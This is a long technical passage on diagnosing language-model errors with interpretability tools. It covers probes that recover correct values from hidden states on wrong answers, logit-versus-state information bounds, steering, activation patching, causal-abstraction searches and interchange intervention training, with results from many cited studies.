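Most importantly for diagnosing errors, the network answered even the inputs outside the dense groups correctly, because the first step discards every wrong answer. The explanation just doesn't cover those inputs. Gemma was right on more than 98% of the binding prompts, including those in the middle of the list, where the explanation by position failed. The trained classifier could still assign a wrongly answered input to a group, but Li and colleagues trained and tested it only on correct answers, so its prediction would be a guess about which causal model to try first.

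## When an answer is wrong, is the right value still inside?

Li and colleagues discard wrong answers before they test an explanation, but researchers can also use wrong answers to diagnose errors. They train a probe to predict the correct value, then score it only on inputs that the model answers wrongly. If the probe still predicts the correct value, they often conclude that the value was present but not used. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) called this "know but don't tell", because probes could locate the crucial information in a long text even when models failed to use it in their answers.

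If the model still contains the right value when its answer is wrong, the repair belongs in its later steps. But a probe can easily beat the model's output on the inputs the model gets wrong, since the model's accuracy on them is zero by definition. It is more useful to compare the probe's accuracy with what it could achieve by guessing.

### Forgetting which value belongs to a key

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied models that fail to report a value stated in the prompt. One task gives values to two keys, such as KEY1 = [apple] and KEY2 = [banana], and asks for the value of KEY1. The other gives one key three values in turn and asks for the first. The values come from a set of about 50 single-token words, and 256 to 2,048 filler tokens follow them. In the main experiments, the filler repeats a wrong value 12 times.

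The researchers divide the errors into two kinds by comparing logits:

gate margin = highest logit of any candidate word − highest logit of any other token

value margin = logit of the correct value − highest logit of any other candidate word

Suppose "apple" is correct and has a logit of 5, while "banana" has 7 and a comma has 6. The gate margin is 1 and the value margin is −2, so the model outputs "banana". This is a binding error, because the answer is of the right type but wrong. If the comma's logit were 8, the gate margin would be −1 and the model would output a comma. That would be a gating error, because the model would not have entered answer mode.

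| Model and task | Filler tokens | Accuracy (%) | Gating errors (% of errors) | Binding errors (% of errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, two keys | 256 | 10.7 | 35.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, first of three values | 256 | 4.3 | 18.5 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, two keys | 2,048 | 38.5 | 1.8 | 98.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, first of three values | 2,048 | 0.1 | 46.1 | 53.9 |

Binding errors are more common than gating errors in every row, but this depends on the filler. When the filler was a single repeated token, 79% of Qwen's errors on the two-key task were gating errors at 256 tokens, and all of them were at 1,024 tokens. In another variant, the prompt assigned only one value and the filler repeated a wrong one. Qwen's accuracy was 24.0% at 256 tokens, but the correct value had the highest logit of any candidate in 90.7% of trials. Restricting the output to candidate words would have fixed most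 of these errors without a probe.

The researchers trained a linear probe on Qwen's final-layer state at the last token, using half of 800 trials, and scored it on the binding errors in the other half. The last column below adds a stricter baseline than the 2% they used.

| Task | Filler tokens | Probe accuracy on binding errors (%) | Guessing among all 50 words (%) | Guessing among the values assigned in the prompt (%) |
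|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 73.9 | 2 | 50 |
| Two keys | 512 | 39.0 | 2 | 50 |
| First of three values | 256 | 35.4 | 2 | 33 |
| First of three values | 512 | 12.4 | 2 | 33 |

All four scores are far above 2%, but only the first clearly beats the stricter baseline. A probe could reach 50% on the two-key task just by detecting which two words the prompt assigns. Even the 73.9% might not mean that the model represents which word belongs to KEY1. In the prompt template, the question is always about the first value and the filler repeats a competing one, so the probe could learn to pick the word that appears less often.

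Changing the question can rule this out. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave models eight pairs of words, such as "lock: balance", then 64 random tokens, then a question about one of the pairs. On wrong answers, probes beat the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight options by an average of 19.6 points across 14 models. The researchers then asked about each item in turn, keeping the list the same. A probe that detected only which words appeared, or which came last, would get 12.5%. The probes averaged 37.1 points above that, so they were detecting something specific to the question. This second test also included questions the models answered correctly, so it is less direct evidence about errors.

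### The inequality behind the claim

Karim and colleagues express "present but not used" as an inequality between amounts of information. Let V be the correct value, H the hidden state and Y the candidate word with the highest logit. I(V; H) is the mutual information between V and H. Because the model computes Y from H, Y cannot contain more information about V than H does. For any probe *f*, the same reasoning gives:

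I(V; H) − I(V; Y) ≥ I(V; *f*(H)) − I(V; Y)

The left side is the information that the state contains and the model's choice doesn't. If the probe's prediction carries more information about V than the model's choice does, the right side is positive, so the left side must be too.

To apply this, the researchers convert accuracy into information with Fano's inequality. If there are M equally likely values and the error rate is ε, then:

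I ≥ ln M − h(ε) − ε ln(M − 1), where h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)

On the two-key task with 256 filler tokens, Qwen's highest-scoring candidate was correct in 25.5% of trials, so its choice carries at least 0.45 nats of information about the correct value (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Applying the formula to the probe's 73.9% gives 2.32 nats. Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give a valid bound, because 0.45 nats is only the minimum that Qwen's choice could carry, and it may carry much more. For example, a model that always chose the candidate listed after the correct one would be wrong every time, but its choice would carry the full ln 50 = 3.91 nats, because anyone who knew the rule could work out the correct value from its answer.

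The researchers treat the probe's figure of 2.32 as a rough guide because Fano's inequality assumes that all values are equally likely, which may not be true among the errors.

### Restating the value

Karim and colleagues also tried to repair the errors by restating the correct key and value every 128 tokens in the filler before the question. With 1,024 filler tokens, this raised Qwen's score from 0 to 399 out of 400 on the two-key task and its accuracy from 0% to 76.3% on the three-value task. The repair failed for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the three-value task at 2,048 tokens, where accuracy rose only from 0% to 0.3%. The researchers attribute this to gating, since Llama no longer answered with a candidate word.

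The 399 correct answers show that Qwen can do the task when the value is nearby, but not that the value was already in the hidden state, because restating it would work just as well if the model had lost it. The probe's score had fallen to 39.0% at 512 tokens, and the researchers report no probe result at 1,024. They designed controls that restate something irrelevant or wrong, but report results only for restating the correct value.

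Ravulapalli and colleagues ran a version that did not require knowing the correct value. They used a probe to read the value from the model's hidden state, then restated that value just before the question. This raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 points across six models, while restating a wrong value in the same format lowered it by 9.6 points. The improvement therefore depended on the restated value, which came from the model's own hidden state. Restating the probe's values lowered the accuracy of the most accurate model by 5.3 points, probably because the probe misread some values that the model would have reported correctly.

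### Causal questions with yes-or-no answers

The same gap appears in questions where the prompt contradicts common sense. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) used 80 questions from CLadder, a benchmark of causal reasoning. One describes a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A model that follows the prompt should give the opposite answer to one that relies on ordinary knowledge.

A linear probe was trained only on questions where the prompt agreed with common sense, then tested on the 80 that didn't. Across nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe was 96.9% to 100% accurate, while the models' own Yes/No answers were 35.0% to 52.5% accurate. The correct answer was "Yes" for 47.5% of the questions, so always giving the same answer would have been about as accurate as most of the models.

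Three controls support the probe result:

- **Counterfactual pairs.** Each question has a partner that reverses cause and effect, and the probe has to give opposite answers to the two. A probe that responded only to the topic would fail.
- **Random directions.** Directions chosen at random reached only 55% to 66% accuracy.
- **Random labels.** When the researchers gave each cause-and-effect pair a random label, probes averaged 64% to 69%.

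Ding and Zhang acknowledge that in the counterfactual pairs, the label is partly confounded with the format of the question, so the probe may respond partly to the order in which the question mentions the two events. The probe also depended on wording. When they trained it on one phrasing of the questions and tested it on another, accuracy averaged 67.2% and was near chance for some pairs of phrasings.

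They therefore built stricter questions that distinguish direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. On these, the probe and the model's Yes/No answers were both 100% accurate for Qwen2.5-14B. This is good evidence that the probe can follow causal structure, but it doesn't reproduce the gap in accuracy between the probe and the output.

Qwen2.5-7B uses the relevant direction, at least for the 30 pairs of commonsense questions tested. Projecting it out reduced the difference in output probabilities between a question and its reversed partner by 96.3%. Projecting out a direction fitted to nonsense questions reduced the difference by 31.7%, and projecting out a random direction increased it by 0.7%. But moving the state along the relevant direction changed Yes/No accuracy by at most 2.5 points, which is too small a change to detect with 80 questions.

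Copying a whole hidden state from a question that Qwen had answered correctly fixed 24 of 42 errors, compared with 13 for a random state. This reveals little about the original states, because the researchers copied the state after the model's last layer, where the hidden state alone determines the output. The model therefore gave the other question's answer.

Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy depended on the form of the question. It was 98.8% when the model had to choose between an arrow from the first event to the second and an arrow in the opposite direction. Using the letters A and B as answers doesn't by itself explain this, because accuracy was only about 38% when option A was "Yes, it causes it" and option B was "No, it does not". The model can therefore express the direction in some formats. The correct arrow was option A in the analysis that compares the two formats, so repeating the arrow test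 with the options in both orders would rule out a preference for one letter.

### A wrong choice from informative scores

All these studies compare a probe with the model's single chosen answer. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) argue that this comparison cannot show that the model lost the information. In their counterexample, the correct answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the hidden state is Z, and the logits for the two answers are (0, Z − 2).

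| Correct answer Z | Hidden state | Logits for 0 and 1 | Model's answer | Answer decoded from the state | Answer decoded from the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | (0, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model always answers 0 because the second logit is always negative, so it is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe of the hidden state is right on every one of these errors. The second logit is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1, so Z can be read from the logits just as well as from the hidden state and is not lost on the way to the output. Adding 1.5 to the second logit would correct every error.

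In general, let R be the final hidden state, S the logits and Ẑ the model's answer. The remaining uncertainty about Z can only stay the same or grow at each step:

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

In the example, these are 0, 0 and 1 bit. All the information disappears when the model picks the highest logit, and none disappears between the hidden state and the logits. Comparing a probe with the model's answer measures both steps together, so it cannot show which one loses the information.

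Something similar happens in real models. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* gave Qwen3.5-9B logic questions with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown", and scored each answer by the log-probability of its full text. The model chose "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 33.3%. The researchers then added one constant to every score for "true" and another to every score for "false". For one question whose correct answer was "true", the scores changed as follows:

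| Answer | Original score | Constant | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | −5.89 | +3.25 | −2.64 |
| False | −6.18 | +1.55 | −4.63 |
| Unknown | −3.49 | 0 | −3.49 |

The two constants raised accuracy on the 1,000 questions to 60.2%. The researchers chose them without using any correct answers, by making the three predictions about equally common on a separate set of questions. This works only if the three answers really are about equally common. The constants are the same for every question, so the original scores must already have contained information about the individual questions.

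A probe of the hidden state still did better, at 83.0%. The remaining gap of about 23 points doesn't measure how much information the scores had lost, because the probe learned from labelled examples and had far more adjustable weights than two constants.

### A fairer comparison

To find out whether information is lost between the hidden state and the logits, researchers need to train a decoder on each, using the same questions and the same labels. If the hidden-state decoder does reliably better on new questions, that is evidence that the output step loses information.

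Ravulapalli and Chadha made this comparison with Pythia-1.4B, a language model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. Each prompt contained six pairs of words, and the decoders had to identify the correct word from 25 candidates. The researchers trained and tested the decoders on differently worded prompts. On the 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, the logit decoder's log loss was 0.007 lower than the hidden-state decoder's (95% interval from 0.179 lower to 0.162 higher). They therefore detected no advantage for the hidden state.

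This result is too weak to show that the state and the logits contain equal information. The state decoder was right on 14.0% of the errors and the logit decoder on 18.1%, while guessing among the six words in the prompt would give 16.7%. Each decoder had only about 20 training examples per word, and the change of wording may have made the task harder. Since neither decoder clearly beat guessing, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The result does show that the gap between a probe and the model's answer does not justify inferring a loss of information.

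The same study has a stronger result on a different task, in which six models had to track the value of a variable through Python programs. When the models answered incorrectly, probes recovered the correct value far more often than chance, but the probe did not outperform the model's own logits in any of the six.

The output step seems to be at fault early in training. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) kept hidden states fixed and replaced the output matrix, which converts them into logits, with matrices from other stages of training. Given "The keys to the cabinet", an early hidden state of Pythia-1B produced "is" with the output matrix from the same stage and "are" with the final one. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512 of 143,000, a probe classified the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly. With its own output matrix, the model chose between the two verb forms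 at chance, and the best matrix from the intermediate stages did no better.

The states therefore separated singular from plural along a direction that none of these matrices turned into a preference for the right verb. He and colleagues compared only the logits of the two verb forms, so a decoder with access to every logit might still have found the information. The gap closed on several tasks as training continued, so this explanation applies mainly to models early in training.

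### Steering towards the probe's answer

If the right value is readable, researchers can try to make the model output it. Ravulapalli and colleagues and then Ravulapalli and Chadha changed the hidden state at one layer and let the remaining layers run:

h′ = h + 0.5 ‖h‖ u

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state, and u is a unit vector pointing from the model's answer towards the probe's answer. If the two answers agree, the state doesn't change. The table shows how many of Pythia-1.4B's errors this steering corrected at three stages of training, compared with steering towards the true answer or in a random direction.

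| Training step | Errors | Fixed by steering to the true answer | Fixed by steering to the probe's answer | Fixed by a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

In the fully trained model, steering to the probe's answer fixed 174 of 271 errors, while a random change of the same size fixed 21, so the direction of the change clearly mattered. At step 8,000, steering to the true answer already fixed 239 of 298 errors, but steering to the probe's answer fixed only 56. The two interventions are identical whenever the probe is right, so the probe must have been wrong on at least 239 − 56 = 183 of those errors.

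A count of repaired errors leaves out any correct answers that steering breaks. In a closely related version of the experiment on all 400 test questions, steering raised the fully trained model's accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%, but at step 8,000 it lowered accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%. Ravulapalli and colleagues found an average gain of 16.8 points across eight models, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering broke 36% of the answers that had been correct.

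A failed repair doesn't show the value was missing. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, steering fixed only 18% of errors even when the researchers supplied the true answer, so no probe could have done much better at that layer. On a similar task, restating the value a probe had read from the same model raised accuracy from 27.9% to 68.7%.

A successful repair doesn't show what went wrong either. In the counterexample with logits (0, Z − 2), moving the hidden state from 1 to 3 changes the logits from (0, −1) to (0, 1) and corrects the answer. But the network had not lost or ignored Z. It answered wrongly because the second logit was always too low. Steering shows only that the later layers can respond to a stronger push towards the right answer.

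### Which faults can this evidence tell apart?

The model's logits alone can show whether it failed to give the right type of answer or chose the wrong candidate, and whether a constant bias is hiding a correct ranking. These checks take little compute, so it makes sense to do them before training a probe.

For the remaining errors, a probe that beats a strict baseline shows that information about the correct value reached the hidden state. If the probe fails, the value may still be there, as *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out, citing Nadaf's results on steering. If the probe succeeds, a matched decoder of the logits can test whether they also contain the information. None of these tests shows why the model gave the wrong answer.

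When a model has to compute a value, as in arithmetic, a probe may find the inputs instead of the result. This is less of a problem in the binding tasks, where the correct value is a word in the prompt and the model only has to keep it and retrieve it. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested probes on a task in which the contents of boxes change. The probes could read the original contents with 54% to 87% accuracy, but the current contents with only 0% to 29%.

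An adder that answers 3 to "7+5+1=" raises the same difficulty. If a probe reads S = 12 when the adder makes this error, the network may have computed 7+5 correctly, or the probe may have done the addition itself.

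## Can the faulty step be located and repaired?

To find a faulty step, researchers can change a hidden state while the network processes an input it gets wrong. If the answer becomes correct, they have found a place where a repair works, but the fault may have started elsewhere.

### An early repair guided by probes

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, tried to locate and repair the faulty step in a language model that sometimes gave verbs the wrong number. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", for example, the verb must agree with "estimate". The model was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and updates its internal state after each. Such models often make agreement errors when a noun of the opposite number, called an attractor, stands between the subject and the verb.

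The researchers trained linear probes to predict from the model's states whether the verb should be singular or plural. In one part of the upper layer, the probes averaged 91% accuracy on sentences the model got right and 65% on sentences it got wrong. They then looked at sentences with the attractor three words after the subject and the verb three words after that. When the model chose the wrong verb form, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before the attractor appeared. After the attractor, their accuracy fell below chance.

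Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the states no longer contained the subject's number. But a probe that chooses only between singular and plural and scores below chance is usually reading the wrong number, so the attractor's number may have replaced the subject's.

To attempt a repair, the researchers paused the model after the subject and compared the probe's prediction with the correct grammatical number. They moved the model's internal states a small step in the direction that reduced the probe's error, then let the model process the rest of the sentence. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on 41 ordinary sentences (three more correct) and from 70.7% to 75.6% on 369 nonsense sentences with the same grammar (18 more correct).

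The repair suggests that the model uses some of the information the probes read. But the researchers did not compare it with a random change of the same size or with a repair at a later word, so it is weak evidence that the subject was the best place to intervene. The repair also required the correct grammatical number, which for a new sentence someone would have to work out another way.

### Copying states from a correct run

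Later studies often take the repaired state from another run instead of calculating it with a probe. They pair an input that the network gets wrong with a closely matched one that it gets right. They save the hidden states from the correct run, then rerun the failing input many times, each time copying in the saved state for one layer and one token position. This procedure, called activation patching, shows which layers and positions restore the right answer when their states are replaced.

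Suppose an adder answers 13 to "Add 7+5+1=" but 3 to "Total 7+5+1=". It computes S = 7+5 at the token "5" in layer 4, copies S to the last token in layer 8, and adds the 1 in layer 10. The word "Total" disrupts layer 4, which then stores 2 instead of 12.

| State copied from the correct run | What it brings | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First word, after layer 2 | "Add" in place of "Total" | 13 |
| "5", after layer 3 | Nothing new, because S does not exist yet | 3 |
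| "5", after layer 6 | S = 12 | 13 |
| "5", after layer 9 | S = 12, too late for layer 8 to copy it | 3 |
| "=", after layer 9 | S = 12 | 13 |
| "=", after layer 11 | The answer itself | 13 |

Four of these six copies correct the answer, but the error occurs only in layer 4. A successful copy shows that the new state, together with everything the researcher left unchanged, is enough for the later layers to answer correctly. The copy at the first word works because it removes the trigger, and the copies at the last token work because they supply a result that the faulty step should have produced.

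Comparing results across layers is more informative than any single success. Copying the state at "5" fails after layer 3 and works after layer 6, so the two runs must begin to differ in a way that matters at this token between those layers. This comparison still requires closely matched inputs, because if the correct run had used different numbers, a copied state could change the answer for reasons unrelated to the fault.

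### Right facts, wrong combination

In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) used patching to study vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each problem showed up to eight cards, each listing an item's cost, weight, colour, type and compatible items. The model had to pick the one set of items, usually three, that met every constraint, such as a budget.

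With the whole grid in view, Qwen2.5-VL-3B could answer questions about every field of every card in 362 of the 400 eight-card problems. On those 362, it picked a valid set only 21 times (5.8%), while picking three cards at random would succeed 1.8% of the time. Gemma-3-27B, which made no mistakes when reading single cards, succeeded 19.8% of the time. Supplying the facts as text raised its success rate only to 33.5%, so trouble with the image explains at most part of its failures.

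On eight-card problems, linear probes on the models' hidden states predicted whether a given card belonged to the solution with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73 across four models. They were worse at predicting whether the model would answer correctly, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.61. The hidden states therefore held information about parts of the solution, but cards predicted separately may not form a valid set. The probes may also have relied on simple clues, since a cheap card with many compatible partners is more likely to belong to the solution.

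For the patching experiment, Dai and colleagues turned one card outside the solution into a decoy. They made it cheap, light and the right colour, but incompatible with the other items, so the correct answer stayed the same. They kept the problems that a model solved without the decoy but failed with it, which gave 99 four-card problems for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They then replaced the states at every prompt position after one of the model's 36 layers with those from either the same problem without the decoy or an unrelated problem.

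| Layer (counting from 0) | Errors fixed by states from the same problem | Errors fixed by states from an unrelated problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.0% | 0% |
| 24 | 87.9% | 0% |
| 27 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The 96% at layer 0 is unsurprising, because replacing the whole prompt after the first layer is close to showing the model the original problem. The result therefore gives little evidence about where the decoy causes the error.

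The sudden fall between layers 24 and 27 doesn't mark the faulty step either. The model writes its answer as several tokens, and the researchers did not replace the states at those tokens. By layer 27, the information needed for the answer has probably already passed from the unrepaired prompt to the answer tokens. If so, the fall marks where information leaves the prompt. Dai and colleagues likewise describe the result as a range of layers in which recovery is possible, not as the place where the error began.

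Copying states at only some positions showed how the information moved. At layer 0, copying the image token states fixed nearly all the errors, while copying the text token states gave no advantage over copying states from an unrelated problem. At layer 24, copying the image token states gave an advantage of 37 percentage points, copying the text token states gave 36, and copying both gave 88. Information from the image seems to have spread into the text positions by then, so a complete repair needed both.

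All of these errors came from a decoy, and they may differ from the errors the model makes on ordinary eight-card problems. The samples for the other models were also small, with 34 to 60 four-card problems each and as few as six eight-card problems.

The most effective repair was to have the models copy the facts from the cards into a structured list and let an ordinary program search for the valid set, with no change to the hidden states. On eight-card problems, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 11.8% to 96.8% and Gemma-3-12B from 14.0% to 89.5%. Gemma-3-4B fell from 10.3% to 0.5% because it usually left some cards off the list. The program received the constraints in machine-readable form, which made the task easier, but the gains are still strong evidence that combining the facts was the weak step for the first two models. Asking for written reasoning also helped a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct,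 which went from 5.6% to 48.2% on 195 problems.

### Several ways to choose a pronoun

An error is harder to trace when several processes compete to produce the answer. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studies passages like this one: "The plumber said they were tired. The guest was cheerful because she had slept well. The plumber said that ___ had fixed the sink." The right pronoun is "they". A model that repeats the latest pronoun will choose "she", and one that follows the stereotype of a plumber will choose "he".

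The researchers wrote causal models of three methods: binding the pronoun to the right person, recency and stereotype. They then used Boundless DAS to search for each method in six language models. They found a matching subspace for every method in every model, with the best IIA between 0.60 and 1.00. Binding scored highest in OLMo-2-7B, at 0.94, and stereotype scored highest in Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.84. Moderate scores mean little here because there are only three pronouns and the methods often predict the same one.

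To see whether the subspaces differed, the researchers tested each on inputs designed for another method. The recency subspace was distinct from the other two. On one such test in Qwen2.5-7B, it reached an IIA of 0.90, compared with 0.32 for binding and 0.39 for stereotype. The binding and stereotype subspaces mostly succeeded and failed together. Both methods link a pronoun to an occupation, so the swaps could show whether the model had repeated the last pronoun or used one of the other two methods, but could not cleanly separate those two from each other.

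Trinley and colleagues then combined the methods, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues had done for binding. If *g*, *r* and *s* are the pronouns that binding, recency and stereotype predict, the combined model gives each pronoun *a* this score:

score(*a*) = w_G × (1 if *a* = *g*) + w_R[*r*] × (1 if *a* = *r*) + w_S[*s*] × (1 if *a* = *s*)

On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the predicted probabilities after a softmax scored 0.915 to 0.995 against those of the ten models in this part of the study. The paper overstates this result by describing it as explaining 91% to 99.5% of model behaviour. If a model gives the three pronouns probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, a guess of one-third each already scores about 0.95 on this scale.

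Comparing the versions is more useful. Dropping binding changed the similarity by at most 0.024 and sometimes improved it. Dropping both recency and stereotype lowered it from 0.915 to 0.700 in Qwen2.5-7B, the largest fall. This suggests that the models rely mainly on the two shortcuts. However, binding was at a disadvantage because it had only one adjustable weight, while each shortcut had a separate weight for every pronoun.

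The study also found a possible repair. The researchers looked for attention heads, the separate units within an attention block, that copy the most recent pronoun. Removing one such head from Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy from 46% to 90% on 50 test examples, while removing a random head lowered it slightly. Removing 21 heads from Llama-3.1-8B also helped. In the other four models, removing the corresponding heads lowered accuracy, even though the diagnosis was the same. Because copying recent words is useful in much ordinary text, a permanent removal would need testing well beyond pronouns.

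### A carry digit that no swap could change

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) searched for the carry digit in the language model Olmo-3-7B, comparing two of the versions its developers released from several stages of training. The earlier version had been trained on example answers. The final version had also learned from preferences between answers and from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Both versions wrote out their working as they added.

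Linear probes at the end of the prompt predicted the carry into a column with 71% accuracy in the earlier copy and 74% in the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. A probe could reach this accuracy using the separate input digits, even if the model had not computed the carry.

Dalton therefore tested the carry with swaps. In 2,314 + 1,452, no carry enters the tens column and the answer is 3,766. Copying in a carry of 1 from a problem such as 4,128 + 3,238 should change only the tens digit, making the answer 3,776. Dalton trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs of this kind, used another 256 to choose among four layers and two positions, and tested the best alignment on 64 new pairs.

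| Result on the 64 new pairs | Earlier copy | Final copy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer as predicted | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Intended digit changed as predicted | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits unchanged | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The figures in the first row represent one and eight successes. Each alignment swapped about half of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions, so the alignments were large enough to hold a carry. Two simpler interventions also failed. Moving the state along the probe's direction had no more effect than moving it in random directions, and copying whole states at eight tokens never produced the complete predicted answer.

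### What a failed search means

The model may have no carry variable, which could explain Dalton's result. This may be true of Llama, which seems to store sums as angles. Researchers can test this explanation by searching for the variables that a different method of addition would use. If they find those variables but not the carry, their causal model was probably wrong.

Alternatively, the carry may exist in a form the search could not move. It might be non-linear, or the model might keep it in several places, possibly including its own written working in Dalton's experiments. If the working already contains "carry the 1", the model can read the carry from the text again after someone changes a hidden state. Dalton found some support for this by blocking the final model's attention to parts of its working. Blocking only the step that used a carry changed the relevant digit about as often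 as blocking a random step. Blocking the preceding step as well did more damage than blocking a random pair.

Researchers can search for non-linear codes. For example, *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) uses swaps to learn a reversible non-linear map of the hidden state. Widening the search this way makes a false match easier to find, so a success would need to be checked with the controls on untrained networks.

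The search itself may also have failed. Dalton trained on about a thousand pairs and tried only eight combinations of layer and position. Correct answers can also be poor training targets on inputs the network gets wrong. When Muratore and Mathis trained on the network's own probabilities, their score for Gemma 2 2B fell only from 90.2% to 89.3% after they stopped filtering out wrong answers.

Dalton says the null results do not distinguish between these explanations. A good check would be to run the same search for something the network must hold, such as the digit it is about to write. If that search also fails, the method is probably at fault. Researchers could also try the search on a network they have trained to contain a carry.

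### Training a network to follow a causal model

Geiger and colleagues introduced a way to do this, called interchange intervention training (IIT), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. It uses the same swaps as an interchange intervention, but when the network gives the wrong answer after a swap, training changes the network. For base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 7), the researchers choose a part P to hold S, copy it from the source run, and train the network to answer 12. The loss over pairs of inputs *x* and *x*′ is:

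L(θ) = Σ loss(N_θ(*x*, with P set to P(*x*′)), H(*x*, with S set to S(*x*′)))

Here N_θ is the network with weights θ, and H is the causal model. DAS keeps θ fixed and searches for P, while IIT keeps P fixed and adjusts θ. If the loss reaches zero for every pair, the causal model is an abstraction of the network.

A tiny network that computes "and" shows the difference this makes. Its two inputs are 0 or 1, and each of its two internal units is supposed to carry one input. The network outputs yes if the units add up to more than 1. With inputs (0, 1), the units hold 0.05 and 0.50, and with (1, 0) they hold 0.45 and 0.05. Copying the first unit's value from the second run into the first gives 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, so the network outputs no. The correct output is yes, because both inputs should now count as 1. The network is right on all four ordinary inputs but gives the correct output on only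 26 of 32 swaps. After a single IIT update, it is right on all 32.

The researchers also trained larger networks with IIT and tested them mostly on inputs that combined familiar elements in new ways. In one task, an image contains four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the others is the answer. In another, a network follows commands to move around a grid. They compared IIT with ordinary training and with training that adds linear probes and adjusts the network so that the probes can decode the intermediate variables.

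| Test accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | With probes | IIT | IIT with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a digit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.9 | 96.0 |
| Commands with new colour combinations | 56.0 | 76.9 | 74.1 | 80.4 |
| Commands with new size combinations | 41.7 | 39.5 | 65.7 | 74.8 |
| Routes in a new direction | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 14.7 |
| Routes of a new length | 5.7 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 25.8 |

On the digit task, making the variables decodable did not improve accuracy on the new combinations. IIT improved it, but largely because its swaps could move a digit's representation from one corner of the image to another, which supplied pairings of digit and corner that the training images had excluded. Without swaps between corners, IIT scored 0.1%. Rearranging the corners of the images, with no internal swaps, raised accuracy to 90.9%, so the swaps inside the network added about three points.

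BERT had only partly represented the relation between corresponding phrases. Researchers used interchange intervention training (IIT) to make it represent a relation of this kind fully, and accuracy rose from about 90% to nearly 100% when they placed the relation in the middle or later layers. But training on new sentences made by exchanging phrases also gave perfect accuracy, while interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stayed very low. BERT could therefore stop making the errors without acquiring the missing structure, so the success of IIT doesn't prove that the lack of this structure had caused them.

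Later work has used IIT for other purposes. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) builds a causal graph into networks that predict blood glucose for people with type 1 diabetes, and cautions that the results depend on how the graph maps onto the network. In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) use IIT to train a system that explains the decisions of a classifier for images and text. The system learns to respond to swaps as the classifier does, but the classifier stays frozen, so this use explains errors without repairing them.

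### Temporary edits and retraining

A temporary edit to a hidden state affects one run and leaves the weights alone, so researchers can try hundreds of places with little effort and undo any harm. Such edits are good for testing a diagnosis but awkward as repairs, because someone has to know when the network is about to fail and what the state should be. Giulianelli and colleagues supplied the correct grammatical number, and in the patching study the replacement states came from a version of the problem without the decoy.

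IIT changes the weights, so the trained network needs no intervention while it runs. But *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that researchers must supply a causal model and decide where in the network its variables should go. They also need to check that training has not damaged other abilities, and that the network's good behavior is not limited to the unusual states that swaps create.

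Retraining also destroys some of the evidence about the original fault. Suppose an adder first computes T = *b* + *c* and makes mistakes when it adds *a*. IIT could teach it to compute S first instead, and its accuracy and IIA for S might become perfect, although S had nothing to do with the mistakes. It makes sense to try temporary edits first and keep a copy of the original network. If setting S to its correct value fixes most of the failures, training the network to compute S properly is a reasonable next step. If it fixes none, an improvement after retraining would not show that S had been the problem.

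## Can internal variables predict which answers will be wrong?

In the repair experiments, researchers had an answer key to show which answers were wrong, but people mostly ask models questions whose answers nobody has checked. Correctness prediction gives each answer a score that is higher when the answer is more likely to be right. People could then check the lowest-scoring answers by hand or send those questions to a stronger model.

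Researchers train an error predictor on questions with known answers, but they need it most on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to make more mistakes. A predictor that relies on superficial signs of difficulty may stop working when the wording or format changes. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether scores based on variables found with DAS still predict errors after such changes.

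### Four ways to score an answer

The simplest score is the model's confidence, which is the average log-probability it gave to the *n* tokens of its answer:

confidence = (1/n) Σ_i log P(token_i)

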